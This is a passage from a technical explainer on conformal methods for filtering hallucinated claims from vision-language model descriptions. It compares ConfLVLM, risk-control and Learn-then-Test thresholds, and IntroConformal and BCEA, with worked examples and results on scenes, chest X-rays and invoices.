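The accuracy gains and answer rates are specific to those models and datasets. If 80% of the service's claims are already correct, no filter can raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The number of claims a filter keeps depends on how well its score ranks claims about images. With 200 hallucinated claims, the high-confidence rule misses an average of 2.5% of hallucinations. For LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of COCO photographs, the bell-curve calculation estimates that lowering the miss rate from 5% to 2.5% reduces the share of correct claims kept from 36% to about 25% with the Yes probability, and from 12% to about 7% with CLIP.

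## Setting a threshold that limits errors in whole descriptions and reports

A threshold that misses 5% of hallucinated claims can still let many faulty descriptions through. If a description contains three false claims, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 14% of the time. To limit the response error rate, the service instead calibrates on whole responses. It turns each response into a single number and applies the rank argument to those numbers.

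### The origin in text models

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced this approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Conformal prediction usually returns a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Nobody can list every possible paragraph, so Mohri and Hashimoto let a piece of text represent the set of all statements that would imply it. "There is a dog" represents a larger set than "a dog is asleep on a blue sofa", because more scenes make it true. Deleting claims from a response enlarges its set. Once the set contains a correct account of the facts, everything left in the response is true.

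The method deletes the lowest-scoring claims until the remaining claims are all correct with the chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto tested it on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled the claims by hand. The scoring method that worked best counted how many of five new answers supported each claim. For short biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed around half of the claims. For questions typed into a search engine, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, the share rose by a similar amount, and the filter removed about a tenth of the steps.

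### ConfLVLM step by step

Li and colleagues adapted the method to images. ConfLVLM processes each new photograph in five steps.

1. The vision-language model writes a response.
2. A language model splits the response into short claims that make sense on their own. This is normally the language part of the same model, but GPT-4o-mini does the job for two specialised radiology models.
3. The detector scores each claim against the image.
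4. The filter accepts the claims that score above τ.
5. A language model merges the accepted claims into a new response. Its instructions are to reuse the original words and add no claims.

Calibration sets τ. Write C for the claims in a calibration response, F(C; τ) for those that score above τ, and L for the total error in a set of claims. Each calibration response gets the number

S = the lowest τ for which L(F(C; τ)) ≤ λ.

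A high S is bad because it means a serious error had a high detector score. In the description of the sleeping dog, the invented remote counts 3 and the other two errors count 1 each. S then depends on the tolerance as follows.

| Tolerance λ | S | Claims flagged at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0.75 | Remote, dog asleep, blue sofa, mug on table |
| 3 | 0.41 | Blue sofa, mug on table |
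| 4 | 0.30 | Mug on table |
| 5 or more | Lowest possible | None |

Raising λ from 0 to 2 does not help here. The worst error also has the highest score of the three, so any threshold that removes it removes the smaller errors too.

With n calibration responses, the service sorts their values of S and sets

τ = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest S.

### The theorem and its proof

If the calibration responses and the new one are exchangeable, and α is at least 1/(n + 1), then

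P(L(F(C_new; τ)) ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

To prove it, let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. By the rank argument, the new response's S is no higher than the k-th smallest calibration value with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When that happens, τ is at or above the lowest threshold that keeps the new response's total error to at most λ. Raising the threshold further only removes more claims, which cannot increase the total error, so the remaining error is at most λ.

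If no values of S are tied, the probability is exactly k/(n + 1). This exceeds the target of 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1), so the filter is only slightly stricter than it needs to be.

The last step of the proof requires a loss that never increases when claims are removed. A sum of error weights meets this condition, but the share of remaining claims that are wrong does not, because removing a correct claim increases it. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid the problem by defining S as the lowest threshold at which the response is acceptable and remains so at every higher threshold.

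This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. For a high-confidence guarantee, the service can apply the binomial rule to the values of S, provided the responses are independent. With 400 calibration responses and α = 0.1, the service would use the 361st value for the average guarantee and the 371st for 95% confidence that at most 10% of responses fail.

### An example with nine responses

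Suppose the photo-description service has labelled nine descriptions and sets λ = 0, so a single error makes a description a failure. One description has no errors and gets the lowest possible S. The other eight have S values of 0.33, 0.42, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.93.

With α = 0.2, (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so τ is the 8th smallest value, 0.81. Eight of the nine calibration descriptions would be error-free at this threshold. A new description has an 80% chance of being error-free.

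If the new photograph is the one of the sleeping dog, the filter accepts "there is a dog" (0.96) and "there is a mug" (0.88). It removes all three errors, but also the true claim that the dog is asleep. With α = 0.1, τ would be 0.93 and only "there is a dog" would remain. With α = 0.05, the formula requires a 10th value, but there are only nine, so the filter would have to return nothing.

### Scenes, chest X-rays and invoices

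Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM in three settings, each with 400 images for calibration and 100 for testing. GPT-4o labelled the claims.

The scene study used COCO photographs with more than three objects and averaged results over 50 random splits. The figures below show the share of descriptions that still contained any error with CLIP as the detector.

| Model | Unfiltered | α = 0.1, λ = 0 | α = 0.3, λ = 0 | α = 0.1, λ = 2 | α = 0.3, λ = 2 |
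|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 10.2% | 29.1% | 21.2% | 53.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 85.0% | 9.4% | 30.6% | 28.8% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 79.3% | 10.5% | 30.6% | 23.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 28.5% | 49.3% |

With λ = 0, the results are close to the 10% and 30% targets, as expected from the theorem. The λ = 2 columns exceed α because they include descriptions with any error, even one wrong colour, whereas the guarantee covers only descriptions with a total error above 2. In the last column, GPT-4o-mini's unfiltered descriptions already met the limit, so the filter removed nothing.

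The study's main result is that the share of LLaVA-1.5 responses with at least one error fell from 87.8% to about 10%. The abstract wrongly presents the 87.8% as the error rate for individual claims, but the appendix confirms that both figures are shares of responses.

The chest X-ray study used images from the MIMIC-CXR collection and three medical models, LLaVA-Med, CvT2DistilGPT2 and Microsoft's MAIRA-2. Each claim that contradicted the physician's report added 3 to the total error. Each claim that the physician's report neither supported nor contradicted added 2 if implausible and 1 if plausible. The response error rates again matched their targets, but with λ = 0 the filter removed more than 85% of MAIRA-2's claims even when the target allowed 40% of reports to contain an error. Raising λ from 0 to 3 more than halved the share of empty reports. A tolerance of 3 was still restrictive,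 since half of the unfiltered reports had a total error of 7 or more.

The tests on scanned invoices used LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3.5-Vision. Wrong amounts and dates counted 3, wrong fields and items counted 2, and other mistakes, such as misspellings, counted 1. The error rates again met their targets. With λ = 1, the filter removed more than three quarters of LLaVA-NeXT's claims at every target tested.

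Filtering with scores from small specialised models (BiomedCLIP for MAIRA-2's X-ray reports and LayoutLMv3 for LLaVA-NeXT's invoice descriptions) removed fewer claims than filtering with scores based on the writing model's own probabilities. The guarantee held with every score, including one that ignored the image and used only how likely the claim's wording was. A measured error rate that matches the target is therefore not evidence that the detector can identify errors.

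### How much text the filter removes

ConfLVLM's filter found 95.3% of LLaVA-1.5's wrong claims at α = 0.1 and λ = 0. This figure is the recall, R. The precision, P, is the share of removed claims that were actually wrong. Li and colleagues do not report P for this filter, but they give the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = F1 × R / (2R − F1).

For GPT-4o-mini, recall was 0.850 and F1 was 0.100, so precision was 0.085 / 1.6, or about 5%. About 19 of every 20 claims the filter removed were correct. The same formula gives the precision for the other models.

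The filter's choice of which claims to remove added little over the study's baseline, which removes 10% of claims at random. The baseline's precision should therefore equal the share of all claims that are wrong.

| Model | Wrong claims removed | Share of removed claims that were wrong | Share of all claims that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 95.3% | 34% | 33% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 94.5% | 25% | 25% |
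| Llama-3.2-Vision | 93.6% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0% | 5% | 5% |

The claims that ConfLVLM removed were hardly more likely to be wrong than claims picked at random. Li and colleagues point out that it caught about nine times as many of LLaVA-1.5's wrong claims as the random baseline, which caught 10.4%. But it also removed about nine times as many claims overall. Judging by these figures, it removed roughly 90% of all claims, and removing that many at random would catch about 90% of the wrong ones. For GPT-4o-mini, ConfLVLM removed about 84% of all claims and caught 85% of the wrong ones.

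One reason is that CLIP's scores rank most of these models' claims only slightly better than chance. The other is that the target is strict, because with λ = 0, τ must exceed the highest-scoring error in nearly every description. If a description has three independent errors, the chance of missing each one must be below 3.5% for the whole description to be clean 90% of the time.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues report that ConfLVLM removed every claim from 57% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, 65% of Phi-3.5-Vision's and 51% of Llama-3.2-Vision's. An empty description counts as free of errors, so LLaVA-1.5's 10.2% error rate comes entirely from the 43% of descriptions that still had text. Among those, the error rate was 10.2/43, or about 24%. The corresponding rates were about 27% for Phi-3.5-Vision and 21% for Llama-3.2-Vision. The descriptions that users would actually read therefore contained errors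 more than twice as often as the 10% target suggests.

A looser setting keeps much more of the text. For GPT-4o-mini at α = 0.1, raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the share of claims removed from about 84% to about 50%. An invented object counts as 3, so this setting still limits invented objects to 10% of descriptions but allows two smaller errors. With λ = 3, half of Llama-3.2-Vision's filtered descriptions had at least four claims, while three quarters of its unfiltered descriptions had at least ten.

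### Comparison with Woodpecker and other methods

Li and colleagues also compared ConfLVLM with methods that offer no statistical guarantee, using LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 100 images. Woodpecker uses an object detector and several other models to check the objects mentioned in a response, and removes claims whose objects it cannot match to the image. Chain-of-Verification prompts the model to check each of its claims separately. Visual and instruction contrastive decoding compare the model's predictions with those it makes from a distorted image or a misleading instruction. The researchers adapted Chain-of-Verification and both decoding methods to judge individual claims.

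| Method | Wrong claims removed | Responses with no error left |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker | 59.1% | 41% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.0% | 23% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 33.0–35.5% | 20–24% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 41.1–41.5% | 26–27% |
| ConfLVLM | 95.3% | 90% |

Neither column accounts for the deletion of correct claims, so a filter that deleted everything would score 100% on both. ConfLVLM's 90% includes the 57% of descriptions it emptied, so only about 33% were non-empty and error-free. If Woodpecker emptied few descriptions, it produced more usable ones than ConfLVLM did.

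ConfLVLM has a threshold that users can raise if they need fewer errors, an advantage the table doesn't show. Woodpecker has no such threshold, because its check returns only a match or no match. Li and colleagues attribute part of Woodpecker's poor result to the object detector, which often reports objects that are not in the image.

### Omissions, mistakes in merging and the choice of loss

The total error L counts only false statements, and Li and colleagues say that it ignores omissions. Suppose a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs but no collapsed lung, and the model reports both findings correctly. If the filter deletes the claim about the fluid, only the statement that there is no collapsed lung remains. The report's total error is zero, but a doctor reading it could think the X-ray was normal.

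Adding omissions to L would invalidate the proof, because their number rises as the filter removes claims. It might also leave no acceptable threshold, since even an empty response could fail. A service can still measure omissions in its final test. *CARE* (2026), a conformal method for medical summaries, offers a useful labelling scheme that rates each sentence's importance as well as its support. In radiology, it treats a sentence as essential if it determines the overall impression, and a normal finding as essential only if it is the main conclusion. With labels like these, the service could count the essential findings its filter deletes.

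Merging can introduce errors after the filter has finished. A language model might turn "there is a dog" and "there is a mug" into "a dog is lying beside a mug", which neither claim supports. A single word can matter in medicine, where the *CARE* scheme treats a sentence as unsupported if it replaces "intact" with "unchanged". The theorem covers only the accepted claims, not the merged text that the user reads. To fill this gap, Mohri and Hashimoto explicitly assume that the merged text is correct exactly when all the accepted claims are. Without this assumption, someone would have to check a different merged text for every possible threshold. They suggest showing users the claims next to the merged text. The service could also skip merging and return a list, or have people label merged responses in its final test.

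A guarantee also depends on whether L reflects the errors that matter. For *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists checked 970 generated reports on 97 X-ray studies against the images. A report was acceptable if all its clinically relevant findings were correct. By the same standard, 30 of the 97 original reports by doctors were unacceptable. ConfLVLM's X-ray labels came from comparisons with doctors' reports, so they were too strict about findings that a doctor left out, and a false claim could be labelled correct if it repeated a doctor's mistake.

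Kontogeorgis and colleagues also tested calibration with an automatic measure of quality instead of the radiologists' judgement. They used CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from reports so that two reports can be compared. Agreement with the original report, as measured by CheXbert, did not correlate positively with the radiologists' verdicts. The best of the 14 measures they compared was GREEN, which checks for clinically significant errors and had a correlation of 0.70.

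The conformal methods in this study return a set of candidate reports that should contain at least one acceptable report with a chosen probability, rather than filtering claims. When the researchers calibrated for 70% with CheXbert, one method reached 67% to 68% by the radiologists' standard and returned about five of the ten candidates. Another reached 75% to 76%, but only by returning nearly all ten. With 97 test cases, 67% is not clearly below the target. The stronger evidence against CheXbert is that it does not correlate with the radiologists' judgments, so a limit on CheXbert errors is a poor guide to how many reports a radiologist would accept.

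### Later methods that keep more text

The most direct way to keep more text is to use a better score. Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared CLIP and the Yes probability on the scene descriptions and got the following results.

| Model | Empty descriptions, ConfLVLM with CLIP | Empty descriptions, Yes probability |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57% | 25% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65% | 23% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 51% | 13% |

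The comparison is not quite fair because the two systems control different error rates. ConfLVLM with λ = 0 limits the share of descriptions that contain any error, while Atabuzzaman and colleagues limit the average share of a description's accepted claims that are wrong. If one of ten accepted claims is wrong, the description counts as 1 in ConfLVLM's error rate but as 0.1 in the other average. Atabuzzaman and colleagues ran the test with α = 0.1, but after a correction for trying many thresholds, they guarantee that their average is at most 17%.

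For LLaVA-1.5, however, their results also include the share of descriptions with no errors left, which was 91%, close to ConfLVLM's 90%. Subtracting the empty descriptions leaves 66% that had some text and no errors, twice ConfLVLM's 33%. The filter also kept about a third of the correct claims, while ConfLVLM kept roughly a tenth. Most of this gain must come from the better score, since the two systems left errors in nearly the same share of descriptions. The service could use the Yes probability in ConfLVLM's calibration and keep the guarantee on whole descriptions, if it can access token probabilities.

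Another option is to examine the image more closely before rejecting a claim. Xu and colleagues do this by rescoring claims on enlarged crops. They set their threshold to limit the accepted-error rate, but a score from crops would also work in ConfLVLM, which accepts any score. The service must then calibrate on the scores it gets after cropping. Cropping can only raise a claim's score, so a threshold calibrated on the original scores lets through more false claims as well as more true ones. When Xu and colleagues tried using the original threshold, it broke the guarantee on almost every split of the data.

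They also found that re-examining only borderline claims works better than re-examining every claim. On a balanced set of claims about objects, with a 10% limit on the accepted-error rate, the filter could accept 23% of claims without crops but only 19% when it used crops for every claim, because the extra looks also raised the scores of false claims. Re-examining only borderline claims raised the figure to about 26%, with an average of about two extra looks per claim instead of five. The service must fix the borderline range before it sees the calibration data. If it chose the range from the calibration scores, calibration claims and new claims would no longer go through the same procedure, and the rank argument would fail.

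## Setting a threshold that limits errors among accepted claims

Users of the photo-description service hear only the accepted claims, so the accepted-error rate measures how much of what they hear is false. This rate is harder to control than the missed-hallucination rate because its denominator, the number of accepted claims, changes as τ moves. The denominator of the missed-hallucination rate is the number of all hallucinated claims, which does not depend on τ.

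### Why a higher threshold can raise the rate

The description of the sleeping dog is enough to show the problem.

| Threshold τ | Claims accepted | Hallucinated | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.7 removes the true claim that the dog is asleep but leaves the false claim about the remote, so the error rate rises from 25% to 33%. The rate rises whenever the removed claims are more accurate than the accepted claims as a whole. This can also happen in large data sets if a detector gives some false claims its highest scores. In one of FactTest's tests on text, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set.

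A service therefore can't find one safe threshold and assume that every higher one is safe too.

### Conformal risk control and its requirement

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split calibration from yes-or-no failures to losses of any size. Write Lᵢ(τ) for the loss of calibration response i at threshold τ, and B for the largest possible loss. The method uses the lowest τ for which

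(L₁(τ) + … + Lₙ(τ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the responses are exchangeable, the expected loss of a new response is then at most α. With 400 responses, a maximum loss of 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses can total at most 39.1, an average of about 0.098 per response.

The extra B assigns the new response the worst possible loss. Suppose we knew its real loss and chose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 responses was at most α. The new response is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold would be at most α. The formula's threshold is at least as high, because B is at least as large as the real loss. If the loss is monotone, meaning that it never increases as the threshold rises, the expected loss at the formula's threshold is also at most α.

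With a monotone loss, the method keeps the average error close to the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a program that marks the polyp pixels in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The share of a response's accepted claims that are hallucinated is not monotone in the threshold. For non-monotone losses, the same paper proves that the formula can fail completely, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B whatever the target.

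A service could switch to a monotone loss, such as the number of accepted hallucinations divided by the number of claims in the original response. But this loss doesn't measure the error rate among accepted claims. If a filter cuts a description from ten claims to two and one of the two is false, the loss is only 0.1, although half of what the user hears is wrong.

Another repair replaces each loss with the highest value it takes at τ or any higher threshold. The new loss is monotone and the guarantee holds, but the new loss can be much higher than the original. Suppose the highest-scoring claim in a description of 20 is the only false one. At a threshold just below its score, it is the only accepted claim, so the loss is 1. The repaired loss is then 1 at every lower threshold, even where 19 of 20 accepted claims are true. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares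 this with applying the same repair to the average loss instead of to each response. That gives a lower loss curve, but the version in the original paper has a guarantee only in the limit of large samples.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the monotone requirement with stability, which is how little the result changes when one calibration example is removed. For the accepted-error rate, an accepted hallucination counts as 1 − α, an accepted correct claim as −α and a flagged claim as 0. The average is zero or less exactly when the accepted-error rate is at most α. Let K be the largest number of places that the chosen threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one example is left out, and A the share of claims accepted. For α below one half, the theorem implies

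accepted-error rate ≤ α + 2(1 − α) × (average K) / ((n + 1)A).

Dividing by A is necessary because the loss is averaged over all claims, including flagged ones, although the published corollary leaves A out. With 1,000 claims, α = 0.05, an average K of 5 and 40% of claims accepted, the limit is 7.4%. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the detector ranks claims well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the data. The limit then depends partly on an estimate, and it holds only on average over calibration sets.

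### The exact bound for one threshold

A high-confidence guarantee is simplest when the service chooses τ on its tuning set and uses the calibration set only to check it. Suppose the detector accepts n calibration claims, of which k are hallucinated. If each claim comes from a different photograph and the photographs are independent, k follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true accepted-error rate. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the rate U at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

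Σ C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k. Statistical software computes U as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The bound is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation, so it works even when errors are rare.

The detector in the running example accepted 490 claims with 10 errors, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.4% on the error rate. Suppose a weaker detector accepts 400 claims and 12 of them are hallucinated. The observed rate is 3.0% and the upper bound is 4.8%, so the service can still certify a 5% limit. With 13 errors, the bound would be 5.1% and the service could not certify that limit.

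If a threshold fails, the service can't test another on the same data without accounting for the earlier test, because each additional test increases the chance that an unsafe threshold will pass by luck.

### Testing a list of thresholds

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) accounts for these repeated attempts by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. Because the method tests each threshold separately, the loss does not have to be monotone.

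1. Write down a list of N thresholds without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, take as the null hypothesis that the true accepted-error rate is above α, and compute a p-value. For the accepted-error rate, this is the binomial probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n accepted claims if the true rate were exactly α.
3. Certify thresholds by a procedure that keeps the chance of even one false certificate at or below δ.
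4. Use any certified threshold, normally the lowest.

The simplest procedure for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a threshold only if its p-value is at most δ/N. Each unsafe threshold then has at most a δ/N chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. With ten thresholds and δ = 0.05, a p-value must be at most 0.005. The upper bound for 12 errors among 400 claims rises from 4.8% to 5.9%, so the service can no longer certify a 5% limit. To do so, it would need 9 or fewer errors among the 400 claims.

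The alternative is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full level δ, and stop at the first failure. This procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If that threshold fails, testing stops and no later threshold is certified.

The table shows invented results for the five highest of ten thresholds, with a 5% limit. At the other five, the observed error rate is above 5%.

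| Threshold | Claims accepted | Hallucinated | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.018 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% | 0.002 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 0.036 |
| 0.75 | 500 | 22 | 4.4% | 0.31 |

With the Bonferroni correction, only the threshold 0.85 passes, and the service accepts 300 claims. With a fixed order that starts at 0.90 and works down, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 pass before 0.75 fails, so the service accepts 400. But an order that starts at 0.95 fails at the first step and certifies nothing, because that threshold accepts only 40 claims, and the test needs at least 59 to certify a 5% limit even when none of them are errors.

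The starting point therefore matters, and the service has to choose it on the tuning set. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on image classification, they left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. They also describe a version that divides δ among several starting points. In their experiments, testing in a fixed order was much more powerful than the Bonferroni correction, which is better suited to short lists than to the thousand or so thresholds they tried.

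Learn then Test can also enforce two limits at once, for example at most 5% errors among accepted claims and at most half of the correct claims flagged. The service computes a p-value for each limit at each threshold and uses the larger one.

### IntroConformal's procedure

Atabuzzaman and colleagues apply Learn then Test to whole descriptions. For each calibration description, they compute the share of accepted claims that are hallucinated, counting an empty description as zero. They then average these shares over 400 descriptions. A share can be any number from 0 to 1, so the binomial bound does not apply. They use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

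true average ≤ observed average + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 400 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 5.4 percentage points. The margin is wide because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the losses being small. For 12 errors among 400 claims at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 9.1%, compared with 4.8% from Clopper-Pearson.

The procedure picks the lowest threshold at which the observed average plus the margin is at most 10%, so the observed average can be no higher than 4.6%. The guarantee would be 10% if this were the only threshold tested, but every claim's score is a candidate threshold, and 400 descriptions with up to 50 claims each can supply 20,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction replaces δ with δ/20,000, which increases the margin to 12.4 points. The limit supported by the theory is therefore 4.6 + 12.4 = 17.0%, for a nominal target of 10%. Atabuzzaman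 and colleagues report this figure and describe the setting as a demonstration, not a recommendation.

These choices cannot guarantee a 10% limit, because the margin alone is more than 10 points. Fixing a list of only 20 thresholds in advance would reduce the margin to 8.1 points, and the same selection rule would then guarantee a limit of 12.8%. *Learn then Test* recommends an inequality that would help more, combining a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality with a result by Bentkus. Even with all 20,000 candidate thresholds, it would certify a 10% limit whenever the observed average was 3.5% or less.

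### Candidate thresholds taken from the calibration data

Learn then Test requires thresholds fixed in advance, but IntroConformal takes its thresholds from the calibration scores. The published proof does not cover this case, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the threshold does not depend on the data used in the test.

Taking the threshold from one of the 400 descriptions has little effect on the guarantee here. If the threshold comes from a claim in description 17, for example, it is fixed once that description is known, and the other 399 descriptions are still independent of it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds for their average, and the Bonferroni correction already covers every claim that could have supplied a threshold. Leaving out one description changes the guarantee by about 0.03 percentage points, so it still rounds to 17.0%.

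Leaving out the correction for the number of tests is far more damaging. Xu and colleagues tried a variant that scans the calibration scores and applies the uncorrected Clopper-Pearson bound at each one. With δ = 0.1, such a scan has no valid certificate, with or without a second look at the image. In their main experiment, the error rate on test claims exceeded the limit in 11% to 21% of splits.

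### How much text IntroConformal keeps

Using the Yes probability reduced the number of empty descriptions for all three models in the earlier comparison on COCO photographs. The table adds the other settings where it did so. The CLIP column gives ConfLVLM's results, and the error in the last column is the average share of accepted claims that were wrong.

| Images and model | Empty, CLIP | Empty, Yes probability | Average error, Yes probability |
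|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, Qwen2.5-VL | 42% | 0% | 4.5% |
| COCO, Qwen3-VL | 30% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Birds, dogs and cars, Phi-3.5-Vision | 63% | 8% | 5.9% |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | 77% | 40% | 7.5% |
| Invoices, Phi-3.5-Vision | 68% | 53% | 2.0% |

In all nine settings, the average error with the Yes probability was between 0.3% and 7.5%, below both the nominal 10% and the guaranteed 17%.

Even when no descriptions were empty, the filter removed many true claims. For the two Qwen models, 81% and 88% of the claims it removed were correct, and it accepted 15% and 21% of the incorrect claims. It could still meet a limit on errors among accepted claims because these models made few errors before filtering.

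In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 described a photograph of three baseball players, and the threshold was 0.940. The filter correctly accepted the four true claims, whose scores of 0.947 to 0.972 were only slightly above the threshold, and flagged the false claim that each player was holding a bat, which scored 0.619. For a picture of a pizza, however, it flagged the true claim that there was a wine glass on the table, which scored 0.927.

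Counting empty descriptions as having zero error lowers the average. For LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, 25% of descriptions were empty, and the average error was 5.4% over all descriptions but 7.2% over those with any text left.

The comparison of IntroConformal's error rates with ConfLVLM's is unreliable because the two appear to be measured differently. Atabuzzaman and colleagues list ConfLVLM's "risk" on COCO as 10.2% for LLaVA-1.5, 9.4% for Phi-3.5-Vision and 10.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision. These figures appear to be the share of descriptions containing any error, which is the rate ConfLVLM limits. All three are close to its 10% target, and the listed recall and F1 scores match those that Li and colleagues published for that setting. IntroConformal's figures, such as 5.4%, are the average share of accepted claims that are wrong, which can never be higher than the first measure for the same text. IntroConformal's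 advantage is that it keeps more text. The two methods left errors in nearly the same share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, so these results do not show that IntroConformal also makes fewer errors.

### The cost of a strict limit

Xu and colleagues work with single claims instead of whole descriptions, so they can use the Clopper-Pearson bound. Their method, Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA), is motivated by the observation that a filter must flag most claims to meet a strict limit on errors among the claims it accepts. They report that a filter using the blank-image score must flag over 80% of claims to keep the error rate among accepted claims below 5%.

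That figure comes from 1,440 claims about whether an object was present, scored with LLaVA-1.5. At the best threshold, the filter accepted 18% of them. The researchers found this threshold on the same claims they used to measure the error, so it carries no guarantee. In a separate test with a guarantee, the filter accepted 14%.

Half of the 1,440 claims were false, so even a perfect detector would have flagged 50% of them. But if 18% of all claims pass and 5% of those are wrong, the filter also discards about two-thirds of the correct claims.

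### A second look and a new threshold

BCEA rescores some of these claims on enlarged crops of the photograph to try to avoid rejecting them. If the service keeps the old threshold, the guarantee no longer holds, because crops can only raise a score.

Every claim that passed before still passes, and some new claims join them. If w is the share of accepted claims that are new, then

new error rate = (1 − w) × old error rate + w × error rate among the new claims.

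Suppose a filter accepts 300 claims, of which 10% are wrong, and a second look at a crop of the image adds 100 claims, of which 40% are wrong. The error rate among accepted claims rises from 10% to 17.5%. The second look lets in false claims because a crop sometimes makes an absent object seem more likely.

The remedy is to set the threshold on scores that already include the crops. In Xu and colleagues' illustrated examples, this raised the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49. The claim "there is a kite" scored 0.08 on the full photograph, below both thresholds, but 1.30 after a crop enlarged the kite.

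They tested this on 3,000 claims, one per photograph. They used half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split 300 times with δ = 0.1. For the certified versions, they tested 17 thresholds, evenly spaced from −4 to 4, with a Bonferroni correction. The table gives the share of claims accepted and, in brackets, the share of splits in which the error rate on accepted test claims was above the limit.

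| Method | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second look, certified | 14% (0%) | 23% (0%) | 28% (0%) |
| Second look at every claim, certified | 7% (0%) | 22% (0%) | 41% (0%) |
| Second look at borderline claims, certified | 6% (0%) | 32% (0%) | 42% (0%) |
| Second look, new threshold, no correction | 32% (21%) | 43% (11%) | 52% (16%) |
| Second look, observed error at the limit | 37% (55%) | 45% (47%) | 55% (48%) |
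| Second look, old threshold | 47% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 80% (100%) |

With the old threshold, the filter accepted the most claims but exceeded the error limit in every split. A threshold chosen so that the observed error just met the limit, with no margin for chance, exceeded it in about half the splits. Only the certified thresholds stayed within the limit in all 300 splits. Because the splits reuse the same claims, this result shows that the certified thresholds are cautious but does not measure their true chance of failure.

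At 10%, the borderline version accepted more than the 26% of claims mentioned earlier because it chose among seven ranges of borderline scores instead of using one. The ranges were fixed in advance, but the choice among them used the calibration data, so the Bonferroni correction had to cover all 119 combinations of the seven ranges with 17 thresholds each.

The longer list of tests explains the poor result at 5%. With 17 tests, a threshold with no errors needs at least 101 accepted claims to pass, and with 119 tests it needs 139. When Xu and colleagues applied the correction for 119 tests to the filter that takes no second look, its share at 5% fell from 14% to 4%, below the borderline version's 6%.

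The spacing of the thresholds probably also reduced the number of accepted claims. Seventeen values from −4 to 4 are 0.5 apart, while the two thresholds in the kite example differ by 0.33. A service could choose more useful thresholds by looking at the scores in the tuning set.

Raising the confidence level had a small effect by comparison. In a version that used CLIP to choose the crops, moving from 90% to 99% confidence reduced the share of claims accepted from 23% to 19% at a 10% error limit and left it at 41% at a 20% limit. The second look can also take fewer than five extra passes through the model per claim, because the system can stop as soon as a claim's score clears the threshold. Further crops cannot lower the score, so stopping early leaves every decision unchanged. It cut the average from 5 passes to about 4 at a 10% limit and 3.2 at 20%.

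Results on other models were weaker. Xu and colleagues certified four models on about 500 claims each, again using half for calibration. At a 10% error limit, no model had more than 4% of its claims accepted. At 20%, the second look raised the share of claims accepted from 15% to 25% for LLaVA-1.5, from 1% to 18% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 0% to 17% for InternVL2, but only from 1% to 4% for Qwen3-VL.

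### Claims from the model's own captions

The test closest to the photo-description service used LLaVA-1.5's own captions. Xu and colleagues randomly chose one object mentioned in each of 1,563 captions and checked it against the COCO annotations. They found that 20.6% of the objects were absent.

| Limit on accepted errors | No second look | With a second look |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
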